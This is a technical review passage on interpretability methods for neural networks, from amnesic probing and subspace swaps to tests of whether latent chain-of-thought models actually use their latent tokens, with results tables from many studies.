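A more thorough method, called iterative nullspace projection, repeats the deletion until nothing is left for a linear probe to find:

1. Fit a linear probe to the hidden states.
2. Project out the direction or directions it uses.
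3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats guessing.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information by deleting it from the model's last hidden states and measuring how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing hundreds of directions will damage almost any network, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output stage to see whether the labels alone could repair the damage.

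The table shows their results for words that BERT could see in its input, where it scored about 94% before any deletion.

| Information deleted | Probe accuracy beforehand | Correct words after deletion | Correct words after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
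| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily find the starts and ends of phrases, but deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage deletion caused. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. So if deleting information at one layer does no harm, that does not show that the network never used it.

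Deleting grammatical relations greatly reduced accuracy, but random deletion did nearly as much harm, and returning the labels restored accuracy only to 73.8%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and traced the problem to the number of deletions. Removing grammatical relations took 779 projections, although each BERT hidden state has only 768 numbers. They compared the original method with two more precise ones, mean projection and LEACE. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average hidden state of the other classes to the average for that class. LEACE also needs few deletions and is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

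Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of correct words after deleting the property, and then the percentage after the same number of random deletions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
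| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With iterative projection, random deletions reduced BERT's performance more than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the test gives no evidence that BERT used those two. The precise methods show that BERT used all three, but much less than the original experiment suggested. Deleting grammatical relations reduced performance by about 7 or 15 points, depending on the method, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

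### What the corrected test shows

Jiang applied iterative projection to the networks that had seemed indifferent to single deletions, again with random deletions as a control. The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses,

$$\frac{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

which is 0 if deletion has no effect and 1 if it reduces the network to guessing. Jiang trained five kinds of network on Parity and S3, and the average loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations. Random deletions cost at most 0.039.

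Two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, gave similar results after fine-tuning on Parity. Deleting the directions that probes read caused losses of 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, compared with less than 0.03 for random deletions. These losses are probably underestimates, because Jiang stopped after 256 directions, when new probes could still read parity with 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, compared with 50% for guessing. Results also varied widely across the four runs of each model. The evidence from these models is weaker on Dyck, because random deletions alone lowered Pythia's performance by 0.42, and 256 directions are a third of its hidden state.

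These experiments refute the earlier impression that the networks did not use what the probes had found. They are weaker evidence about intermediate propositions such as Greg's occupation, because the probes read the quantity that the networks had to output. On Parity and S3, Jiang also usually deleted that quantity at the last layer, just before the network produced its answer, and it would be surprising if a network could do without the answer there. However, one Mamba run still solved the task after 23 deletions, when no linear probe could read parity.

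One possible explanation is that the network had also stored parity in a nonlinear form, which the method cannot detect or remove. More flexible probes improved accuracy by at most 0.75 points at the layers Jiang examined most closely, so most of the information was probably linear. But a small nonlinear remnant may be enough for later layers to use, and there is no general way to delete one. Jiang cites 2022 work by Ravfogel and colleagues in which hiding information from one nonlinear probe did not hide it from another.

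The layer with the most accurate probe was also a poor guide to where deletion does the most harm. Jiang deleted one direction at a time from every layer of three pretrained models trained on Dyck. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer, but deletion did the most harm at the eighth, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, the probe did best at the last of 24 layers, where deletion lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. The largest loss was 46 points, at the twentieth layer. The larger Pythia-410M had a similar gap. Single deletions leave the information in place, so these losses show how easily a layer's format can be disturbed and do not locate the computation. Even so, someone who wants to change a model's answer shouldn't assume that the layer with the most accurate probe is the best one to edit.

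### Interventions that succeed through an unused route

Deletion can go wrong by leaving information in place, and swaps by giving the network a signal it never receives in normal use. According to Barez and colleagues, deletion tests whether the network can manage without the information, while a swap tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers often swap only a subspace, the part of a hidden state that lies along a few chosen directions, so that everything else stays the same.

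Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a swap can mislead, using a three-unit network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit carries $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

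Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, and swap the part of the hidden state along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(1, 0, 1) \;\longrightarrow\; (2, 1, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$$

The output changes to the source's value, as it would if the swap had replaced the information the network uses, but the third unit is still 1. The direction combines a unit that varies with the input and a unit that affects the output, so the swap pushes information from the first into the second, which is always zero in normal use. Replacing both units completely gives $(3, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1.

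Makelov and colleagues propose checking real networks by repeating the swap with only the part of the direction that later layers respond to. If the effect is about as strong as before, this is evidence against a dormant route.

The same team found the problem in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that swapping one direction inside an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP gave −8% on the same scale. This mismatch is suspicious, but it does not prove that the direction's effect is spurious, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Rejecting unusually large edits would not help either, since the difference between two hidden states along one direction is never larger than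 the full difference between them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so the check may reject correct findings. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) The objection weakens the case for treating every such subspace as spurious, but an intervention can still produce the predicted answer by a route that the network never uses by itself.

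### Swapping a decoded intermediate result

Swapping a whole hidden state is safer in this respect, because the network produced the replacement itself on another input. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) used such swaps on a small model trained with CODI, which teaches a model to reason in latent tokens by imitating written reasoning. CODI has no labels for what each latent token should contain, so reading intermediate results from the tokens is a form of post-hoc probing.

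The model had three layers and six latent tokens. In the simplest task it received three numbers and had to calculate

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 6 and 3, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 25 and the answer is 26. For 2, 5 and 3, $s_2$ is 11 and the answer is 34. Both inputs end in 3, so if the model uses $s_2$ at some position, replacing the first run's hidden state there with the second run's should change the answer from 26 to 34.

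A linear probe could read $s_2$ almost perfectly at all six latent tokens, but the swaps had effects that varied widely from token to token. In the table's second test, the researchers blocked the answer token from drawing on the latent tokens and the markers around them, except at one position. When they blocked every position, accuracy was 3.8%.

| Position | Answer became the other run's after a swap | Accuracy with only this position open |
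|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent tokens | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent token 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent token 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent token 3 | – | 94% |
| Latent token 4 | – | 80% |
| Latent token 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent token 6 | 0% | 28% |

A probe can read the same number at the first and fifth latent tokens even though only the first has much effect on the answer. The fifth still holds something usable, since the model got 47% of answers right when it was the only position open. Swapping it probably has so little effect because the answer token can still draw on unaltered copies at earlier positions. By contrast, the answer token gets almost nothing directly from the marker, but a swap there changes the latent tokens calculated afterwards. Both tests were needed to show where the model first forms the intermediate result and where the answer token later gets it.

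On longer problems, with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results, so the latent tokens did not contain one step each. When they changed the modulus from 50 to a prime number such as 41, even the last intermediate result became unreadable and accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute this to how much of the earlier calculation the model can discard. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of what came before no longer matters, whereas no step discards anything when the modulus is prime, and the model has to keep track of the whole history.

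### Facts that a model reports but does not use

Information can also be available in one context and have no effect in another. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested this with models that process images and text. One problem paired an image of a single cabinet with an instruction to imagine adding two more and then another three. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 1 when asked only how many cabinets there were at the start, but answered 5 when asked for the final number. It answered 6, the correct number, once the prompt stated the starting number.

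The researchers put 160 problems of this kind to three sizes of the model.

| Model | Starting number correct | Of these, final number wrong | Of these, corrected by stating the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 104 | 64 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96 | 11 | 11 |

The two larger models solved every problem when the prompt gave the starting number and the changes in text, so they could do the arithmetic. In a separate set of 47 problems about the relative positions of objects, the 9B model got 11 right unaided and 37 right when the prompt supplied the initial relation. It got only 9 right when the prompt contained the same relation but marked it as irrelevant, so having the relation in the prompt was not enough by itself.

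This gap is between a model's answers to two separate requests, so it isn't direct evidence about probes. In the runs that failed, the model may never have computed the starting number. Zhang and Lu looked for it inside the models with little success. In their main comparison, linear probes for the number after the first change got at most 22 of 32 cases right, no better than a baseline that used only the prompt's words, numbers and length. They also tried 384 swaps in the 9B model on text-only versions of the problems. In one pair, the swap should have changed an intermediate value from 2 to 12, so that adding 3 gave 15. None of the swaps produced the predicted answer, and only 13 changed the answer at all.

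The failed swaps are weak evidence that the model has no such intermediate state. They covered only 16 pairs of problems, and each replaced the hidden state at one token in one layer, so a number stored across several tokens could have survived the swap. Feng and Steinhardt's successful swaps replaced all the hidden states at a country's name.

As a remedy, Zhang and Lu used intermediate supervision, fine-tuning the 9B model to write out the relevant facts and how each change affects them, as well as to answer questions. They tested it on pairs of claims about the result of a change, one true and one false. The model judged both claims correctly in 68.4% of pairs, compared with 38.7% after training on answers alone. The training did not specify where in the hidden states to store the facts, so the results do not show where the model keeps them or whether a probe could read them.

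### Finding a subspace by its effect on the answer

A probe learns from labels and leaves the question of use for later. Some methods instead search a finished model for directions that change its answers in a specified way. Feng and colleagues found the 50 directions that link names to attributes like this, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* makes the approach more general. If $\pi$ is the projection onto the subspace, the swap combines a source state $h_s$ and a base state $h_b$ as

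$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = \pi h_s + (I - \pi) h_b$$

Training adjusts the subspace until swaps have the intended effect, while the model's weights stay fixed. Earlier methods of this kind needed an algorithm for the task to compute the right answer for every swap. Here the researcher only lists the possible answers and specifies how a swap should change the model's answer, and the rest comes from the model's own probabilities.

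For example, one question asks what colour coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A, with "brown" second. A source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. If a subspace carries the position of the answer, swapping in its value from the source question should make the model answer the coconut question with A, the fourth label. This is a stricter test than checking whether the model copies the source's answer, D.

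On a standard benchmark, the method did about as well as the leading alternative when both had the same data and training. Its main advantage for reading a model appears when the model is wrong. The researchers trained subspaces in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on school science questions. In 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question incorrectly, swapping the subspace reproduced the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers evidently makes the subspace reflect the correct answer more and the model's own answer less.

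The researchers also trained a small controller to edit the subspace directly, so that they could request an answer without a source question. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% when the same kind of controller edited a random subspace. The method was much less reliable for the carried digit in addition, at 63.7%.

The method is still a form of post-hoc reading because it searches for a position that suits the network, whereas interchange intervention training changes the network to suit a chosen position. But the search selects a subspace for its effects, so it may favour a direction that produces them through a dormant route, one the model does not normally use, as the paper acknowledges. On the science questions, swapping the learned subspace moved the answer's position correctly 71% of the time on average across Gemma's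 layers, compared with 43% for swapping the whole hidden state. The whole state could do worse because it can also carry over the source input's own label, which would give the wrong answer. However, the subspace may also do better because it activates a dormant route, and the accuracy figures alone cannot rule this out.

Tests with new labels give better evidence of how the model normally works. When both questions used lowercase letters, swaps at one layer succeeded every time. They succeeded in 92% to 96% of pairs when only the source question used digits, but in only 45% to 49% when the base question did. Gemma answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly without a swap, so it must have found many of those answers partly by other means.

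## Does a trained model use what it was taught to store?

Labels can make a network store a proposition at a chosen position, but on MNIST-PVR they hardly changed how the network reached its answers. Experiments on latent tokens help show whether that result is typical. Several groups have trained models with labels of varying detail for these tokens, then deleted or replaced the tokens to see whether the answers changed. The answers often stayed the same, which suggests that the models were not using the stored steps.

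### Why a network can bypass a labelled step

In most designs of this kind, the question stays visible while the model answers. The model computes its latent tokens $z = G(x)$ from the question $x$ and then gives each answer $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x, z)$. Since $z$ depends only on $x$, the model could in principle recompute everything in $z$ from the question. Latent tokens can therefore help only by making the answer easier to compute.

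Reading a stored proposition sometimes makes a question much easier to answer. The watermelon problem takes four calculations in a row, and a network with a fixed number of layers may run out of layers before it finishes. If a latent token already holds 84, the number left after the first harvest, only two calculations remain. But when the question is about Greg's job, the network gains almost nothing by reading WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from a chosen position, because the word "nurse" is still in the passage. Networks should therefore bypass stored propositions most often on questions they can answer directly, and least often on long calculations.

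The usual training loss rewards a model for storing the steps and for answering correctly, but it doesn't require the answer to depend on the stored steps, so the model can bypass them. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALR* that the answering part of the network may give the same probabilities whichever latent tokens it receives. The answer loss then depends only on how well the network answers from the question, while training can still reduce the label loss by making the tokens encode the solution.

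### Four methods with weaker and stronger supervision

Cui, Dai and colleagues compared four methods in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because neither specifies what each latent token should contain. They class SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised. SIM-CoT is CODI with an added decoder that has to write out one reasoning step from each latent token. CoLaR trains each latent token to match the average of the vectors for five consecutive tokens of the written solution, so its labels are vectors, and the five tokens may not line up with a reasoning step.

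One task was arithmetic from GSM8k-Aug. The other, ProsQA, gives the model a list of rules with invented words, such as "Every sterpus is a zumpus", and asks, for example, whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. The model has to find a chain of three to six rules that leads to one of the options. With two options, guessing is right about 50% of the time.

The first test varied the number of latent tokens, down to none. On ProsQA, this made almost no difference to any method except CoLaR, which fell to about chance. On arithmetic, accuracy generally rose with the number of tokens, though CODI with Llama still got around 30% right with none. Another test kept the latent tokens but added strong random noise just before the model answered. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without noise and then with it. In the last row for each model, the noise went into the last token of the written reasoning.

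| Model | Method | Supervision | Arithmetic | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | weak | 37.0% / 20.6% | 99.4% / 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | weak | 55.6% / 27.5% | 100% / 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SIM-CoT | strong | 56.0% / 10.1% | 100% / 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CoLaR | strong | 25.2% / 3.3% | 98.2% / 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written steps | – | 61.7% / 0.0% | 90.6% / 0.4% |
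| GPT-2 | Coconut | weak | 34.1% / 3.8% | 97.8% / 89.0% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | weak | 43.6% / 8.9% | 80.8% / 80.8% |
| GPT-2 | SIM-CoT | strong | 42.2% / 7.1% | 80.6% / 75.6% |
| GPT-2 | CoLaR | strong | 18.4% / 2.8% | 77.5% / 46.8% |
| GPT-2 | Written steps | – | 43.6% / 0.1% | 81.0% / 0.0% |

On ProsQA, only CoLaR clearly depended on its latent tokens. SIM-CoT was trained with a label for every step, but it answered almost as well when noise destroyed those steps, so the labels had not made the model use them.

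The arithmetic results are more favourable to labels. The fairest comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, which differ mainly in the step decoder. With Llama, CODI kept about half of its accuracy under noise and SIM-CoT kept less than a fifth, which suggests that the step labels made the model rely more on its latent tokens. With GPT-2, both kept a fifth or less, so the labels made little difference.

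Cui and colleagues attribute CoLaR's dependence on latent tokens to its strict training targets. This is plausible, but CoLaR differs from the other methods in more than its training targets. It normally sets the number of latent tokens itself, and the researchers had to override this to test it with a fixed number. It was also by far the least accurate of the four on arithmetic, despite its heavy use of latent tokens.

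### Do labels close off alternatives?

Cui and colleagues also argue that stronger supervision makes latent tokens less able to keep several lines of reasoning open. To measure how many remained open, they sampled 100 answers to each arithmetic problem and counted the distinct ones.

The first experiment used a version of Coconut on GPT-2 with improved training. After one latent step, the model gave 28.4 different answers on average, compared with 9.3 after one written step. After five steps, the averages were 15.8 for latent steps and 1.4 for written ones. Latent reasoning evidently leaves more answers open, but the number falls as reasoning proceeds, which does not fit the idea that the model explores every branch in parallel.

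The comparison between methods supports the trade-off less well. With GPT-2, the average number of different answers was 15.8 for the improved Coconut, 13.0 for CODI, 13.6 for SIM-CoT and 3.2 for CoLaR. With Llama, the averages were 10.0, 6.4, 7.5 and 7.6. Adding step labels to CODI slightly increased variety with both models, and CoLaR's answers were unusually uniform only with GPT-2.

It is also unclear how much the variety helps. After five latent steps, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 69% of problems, compared with 44% after five written steps. But the most common answer was correct for only 39.4% of problems, compared with 43.6% after written steps. A model that is unsure would also give many different answers, so the number of different answers may partly reflect uncertainty rather than a set of hypotheses that the model is working through.

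### Latent tokens without labels of their own

Coconut and CODI train models to reason in latent tokens without labelling each token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied both methods on GPT-2 and the 1B Llama model. They inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning early, then compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six latent tokens. On ProsQA and a similar task, PrOntoQA, the models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach the same answer, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it.

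Coconut had seemed to benefit from latent reasoning, since with GPT-2 it scored 98.0% on ProsQA, while a model trained to answer immediately scored 76.0%. But Coconut had been trained on worked solutions and the other model had not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after latent tokens, using the same data for all three. Immediate answers were exactly as accurate as latent reasoning in the Coconut models and within 0.4 points of it in the CODI models. Training on worked solutions had apparently improved the models' immediate answers. Step labels could have the same effect, so SIM-CoT's accuracy gains from them do not show that the model uses the labelled tokens.

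On arithmetic, every model trained only for latent reasoning needed at least some of its latent tokens. The results were less consistent for the four models with three ways of answering. Latent reasoning scored 5.9 points higher than immediate answers in CODI with GPT-2, but in the other three models the difference ranged from 0.9 points higher to 2.4 points lower. A model that is also trained to answer immediately may learn not to rely on its latent tokens, even on arithmetic.

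Dilgren and Wiegreffe then searched the arithmetic models' latent tokens for correct solutions. They compared each token with the vectors for the model's whole vocabulary and kept the ten closest matches. Working back from the final answer, they checked whether the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier, either in another latent token or in the question. They found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. When they searched instead for five solutions taken from other problems, they found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. When the numbers had to come from latent tokens alone, the success rate on correctly answered problems fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models. The tokens in those three models mostly held the results of calculations, not the numbers that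 went into them.

These readings are impressive for models trained without labels on individual tokens, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that they are correlational. The researchers also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. In Coconut with GPT-2, every step of the solution passed at least one of three such checks for 93% of correct answers, and all three for 67%. The tokens therefore follow the question closely, but this evidence is limited too, because the model could still compute its answer without using them.

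Other studies of weakly supervised models mostly agree. In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach removed the latent tokens from four Coconut models on ProsQA, which changed the predictions by at most 1.0%. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues set one latent token at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to arithmetic questions, but mostly less than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. One would expect this difference if models rely on stored steps mainly when a question is hard to answer directly.

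Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach the more favourable conclusion that latent tokens are faithful encodings with a causal role. They found that a simple linear map could reconstruct the hidden states of written reasoning from the tokens, and that small edits designed to favour the right answer changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the kind of edit. However, removing all the tokens changed only 10.7% of answers, and substituting tokens from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% when the researchers substituted written steps. The targeted edits show that the token positions can influence the output, but the network may make little use of that influence by itself, as with the dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues described.

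### Adding step labels to Coconut

Comparing different methods cannot isolate the effect of labels. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, made a more direct comparison by adding step labels to Coconut on ProsQA. They took problems in which changing one rule makes the other option correct, and measured how often the model followed the change. If $A$ is the original correct answer, $B$ the correct answer after the edit, and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, the score is

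$$\Pr\big(\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A\big)$$

where $x$ is the original problem and $x'$ the edited one.

As Coconut's training replaced another written step, taking GPT-2 from two latent tokens to three, the model's accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of edits it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The fall was steepest for problems that had just lost their last written step. Keeping the model at two latent tokens for six extra rounds of training delayed the fall by six rounds. At the end of training, the model still got 96.8% right after edits that left the answer unchanged, so the fall was not simply due to an inability to handle edited problems.

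The added labels trained each latent token to predict the first part of the word reached at the step it replaced. After training, the model followed 30% of edits, compared with 10% without the labels, and it was also more accurate on the original problems. A model that wrote out its steps followed about 73%. The labels therefore recovered about a third of what the model had lost when its reasoning became latent.

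The score measures whether the model attends to the rules that determine the answer, which a model could do without using its latent tokens. It is therefore stronger evidence against shortcuts than evidence that the answer comes from the labelled positions. The comparison also covers only GPT-2 on one task.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues found a clearer failure in DLR, a method that turns written solutions into images, compresses them into a fixed set of codes, and trains a model to produce those codes before it answers. The model learned to store its reasoning in the codes, from which intermediate steps could be recovered, but it also learned to answer without them. Accuracy stayed at about 53% when the codes came from another problem and was 51% when the researchers deleted them. It fell to 1% when the codes were kept but the question was hidden from the part of the model that produces the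 answer.

### Labels computed from pictures

Models that process images offer more evidence about labelled positions. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested LVR, LanteRn, Monet and ILVR. Each model produces latent tokens that are meant to act as a mental image. In training, these tokens have target vectors derived from a helper image, often a crop of the part of the picture that matters for the question.

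The researchers replaced the latent tokens with vectors from an unrelated picture, with noise or with zeros, or removed them. On two benchmarks, every model's accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points under at least one of these changes. On VisCoT, a dataset that most of the models had trained on, LVR scored 73% with its own latent tokens and 78% with none. Supplying the correct target vectors raised accuracy on VisCoT by at most four points, so poor tokens do not fully explain the results.

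Viveiros and colleagues trace the bypass to the training data. A crop contains nothing that the full picture lacks, and the target vectors are a compressed version of the crop, so the model does better by using the picture directly. To test this, they trained a version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of target vectors. It scored 79%, the same as a version that received the correct vectors.

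In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of dependence in Monet and another model, Mirage. Making all of Monet's latent tokens identical changed accuracy by 1 point or less on three benchmarks. They also tested whether the tokens could replace the picture. On 30 questions about details that the tokens should have captured, Monet scored 76.7% with the picture but did worse than guessing from the text when given only the latent tokens.

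*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that a newer model, ReaLVR, depends partly on its latent tokens. Replacing the eight latent tokens that the answer attended to most lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59. The drop was larger than in Monet or two versions of LVR.

### What replacing a latent token can show

Many of these tests put the network in a state that never occurred in training. The noise that Cui and colleagues added typically had more than a hundred times the magnitude of the latent token. On ProsQA, the same noise reduced the accuracy of models with written steps to 0.4% or less, although guessing between the two options would give about 50%. The noise must have disrupted the models' ability to produce an answer at all, so a collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence that a model needed the information than continued accuracy is that it did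 not.

Different replacements can lead to opposite conclusions about one model. On a set of questions about pictures, Viveiros and colleagues found that a version of Monet scored 70.2% with its own latent tokens. The score fell to 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with no latent tokens, but was 69.8% with vectors from an unrelated picture. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern in CODI with Llama on ProsQA. Replacing the latent tokens with zeros changed 36.9% of answers, while using average latent tokens changed 0.4% and noise of the usual length changed 1.4%. A replacement that resembles a normal latent token is therefore the better test. For this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues gave their noise the same mean and spread as Mirage's tokens, and it had a negligible effect.

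A model may also need a latent token to be present without using its contents. Wei, Jiang and colleagues found that RoT, an earlier relative of DLR with continuous latent tokens, scored 43%. Deleting or randomising its tokens reduced this to 1%, but replacing them with tokens from other problems gave 42%, and using the same tokens for every problem gave 43%. The tokens acted as a signal to answer and contained almost nothing specific to the problem. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) tests for the same distinction in models that reason about chemistry by comparing latent tokens generated for each molecule with a fixed prefix shared by all molecules. Researchers can tell whether a model uses the contents of its tokens or only needs them to be present only by changing the contents while keeping the tokens in place.

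Unchanged accuracy shows that a position is unnecessary, but not that the network never reads it. The network may use a stored step when it is available and otherwise rely on the question. In LVR, about 1.8% of the answer's attention went to the latent tokens, even though the model did as well without them. Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, exchanged latent tokens between general-knowledge questions in four Coconut models. Accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points, but between 8% and 23% of individual answers changed. Exchanging written steps changed 53% to 75% of answers and lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. This contrast may understate how much Coconut uses its latent tokens in general, because the models had learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA and not on general-knowledge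 questions.

The most informative replacement is a realistic token that should lead to a particular different answer, as in an interchange intervention. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a test of this kind for its own model, FLaRe. The test inserts the latent reasoning from a twin question while the model answers the original, then measures how often the model gives the twin's answer. A model that only needs some content at that position would not be expected to favour that answer. Setting FLaRe's latent reasoning to zero lowered its accuracy, so not all models of this type bypass their latent reasoning.

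### Making the answer depend on the stored step

If models bypass a stored step because they don't need it, training them on problems that require it should make them depend on it. Viveiros and colleagues tried this with LanteRn in two ways. In the first, they masked the relevant part of each picture but still computed the target vectors from the masked part, so the model could get the information only from its latent tokens.

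They then designed a more realistic task with Tetris-like shapes. The model sees one shape before and after a rotation and has to choose which of four options applies the same rotation to a second shape. Here the helper image shows the second shape after rotation, which the model would otherwise have to work out. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy for different contents of the latent tokens.

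| Contents of the latent tokens | Original pictures | Relevant part masked | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct target vectors | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Vectors from an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| The model's own vectors | – | – | 33% |
| Placeholders in training and testing | 79% | 59% | 34% |

With the original pictures, the contents of the latent tokens made no difference. With masked pictures, accuracy was 75% when the tokens held the correct vectors but only 59% when they held noise, so the model had learned to use them. On the rotated shapes, it depended on them almost completely.

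But the model could not generate useful latent tokens for the shapes on its own. It scored 86% with the correct vectors but only 33% with its own, which was slightly below the score of the version trained with placeholders. Its own vectors were nearly identical from one problem to the next, and matching them to the correct targets worked no better than chance. LanteRn had received the correct vectors as input during training, so it could learn to use them without learning to generate them well. A designer who supplies WorksAs(Greg, nurse) during training could run into the same problem. The later layers might learn to rely on the chosen position before the earlier layers can write the right occupation there.

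Bypass can also become less likely if the model gets less practice in answering straight from the question. Cui and colleagues changed Coconut's training on ProsQA in two ways. They kept mixing in examples from earlier stages, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step, without the remaining steps or the answer. With both changes, noise reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%. With either change alone, accuracy stayed at about 94%. A score of 4.4% is so far below guessing that the noise must again have disrupted the output itself, but the same noise did not do this to the other versions. Together, the two changes seem to have made the model really depend on the latent tokens, without any labels on them.

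CALR, the method that gives Wei, Jiang and colleagues' paper its name, combines labels with a temporary bottleneck:

1. Train a reader to give the answer and the worked solution from a compressed version of that solution, without seeing the question. Then freeze the reader.
2. Train the model to produce latent tokens from the question, so that the frozen reader can recover both the answer and the solution from them.
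3. In the version that answers by itself, hide the question from the answering part in some of the training examples. Show it again when training is over.

The reader does not receive the question, so the model cannot meet the reader's objective by answering directly. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CALR scored 63.8% on GSM8k-Aug, while DLR scored 48.0%, RoT 37.8% and written steps 81.2%. When latent tokens were exchanged between problems and each question was left visible, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 1.4%, so the model now depended on the contents of its tokens. A decoder recovered 74% of the current problem's intermediate values from the tokens, compared with 7% of the values for other problems.

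This is much better evidence of use than SIM-CoT or DLR provides, and the final model can still see the question, unlike a model with a permanent bottleneck. However, the exchange shows only that the answer depends on the latent tokens as a whole. To show that the model uses a particular step, researchers would have to change only the value stored for that step and check that the answer changes as the calculation predicts.

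## Does the reading say what the model represents?

A position can control a network's answer even though its label misdescribes what is stored there, as in the knee x-ray model that Koh and colleagues trained with little weight on the concept labels. A probe's output can also be mislabelled. Feng and colleagues' probes cannot detect negation, so the output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) may reflect only a link between Greg and nursing, which is weaker than the claim that Greg is a nurse.

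Post-hoc probes tend to go wrong by picking up a correlate of the labelled proposition, and trained positions by leakage.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

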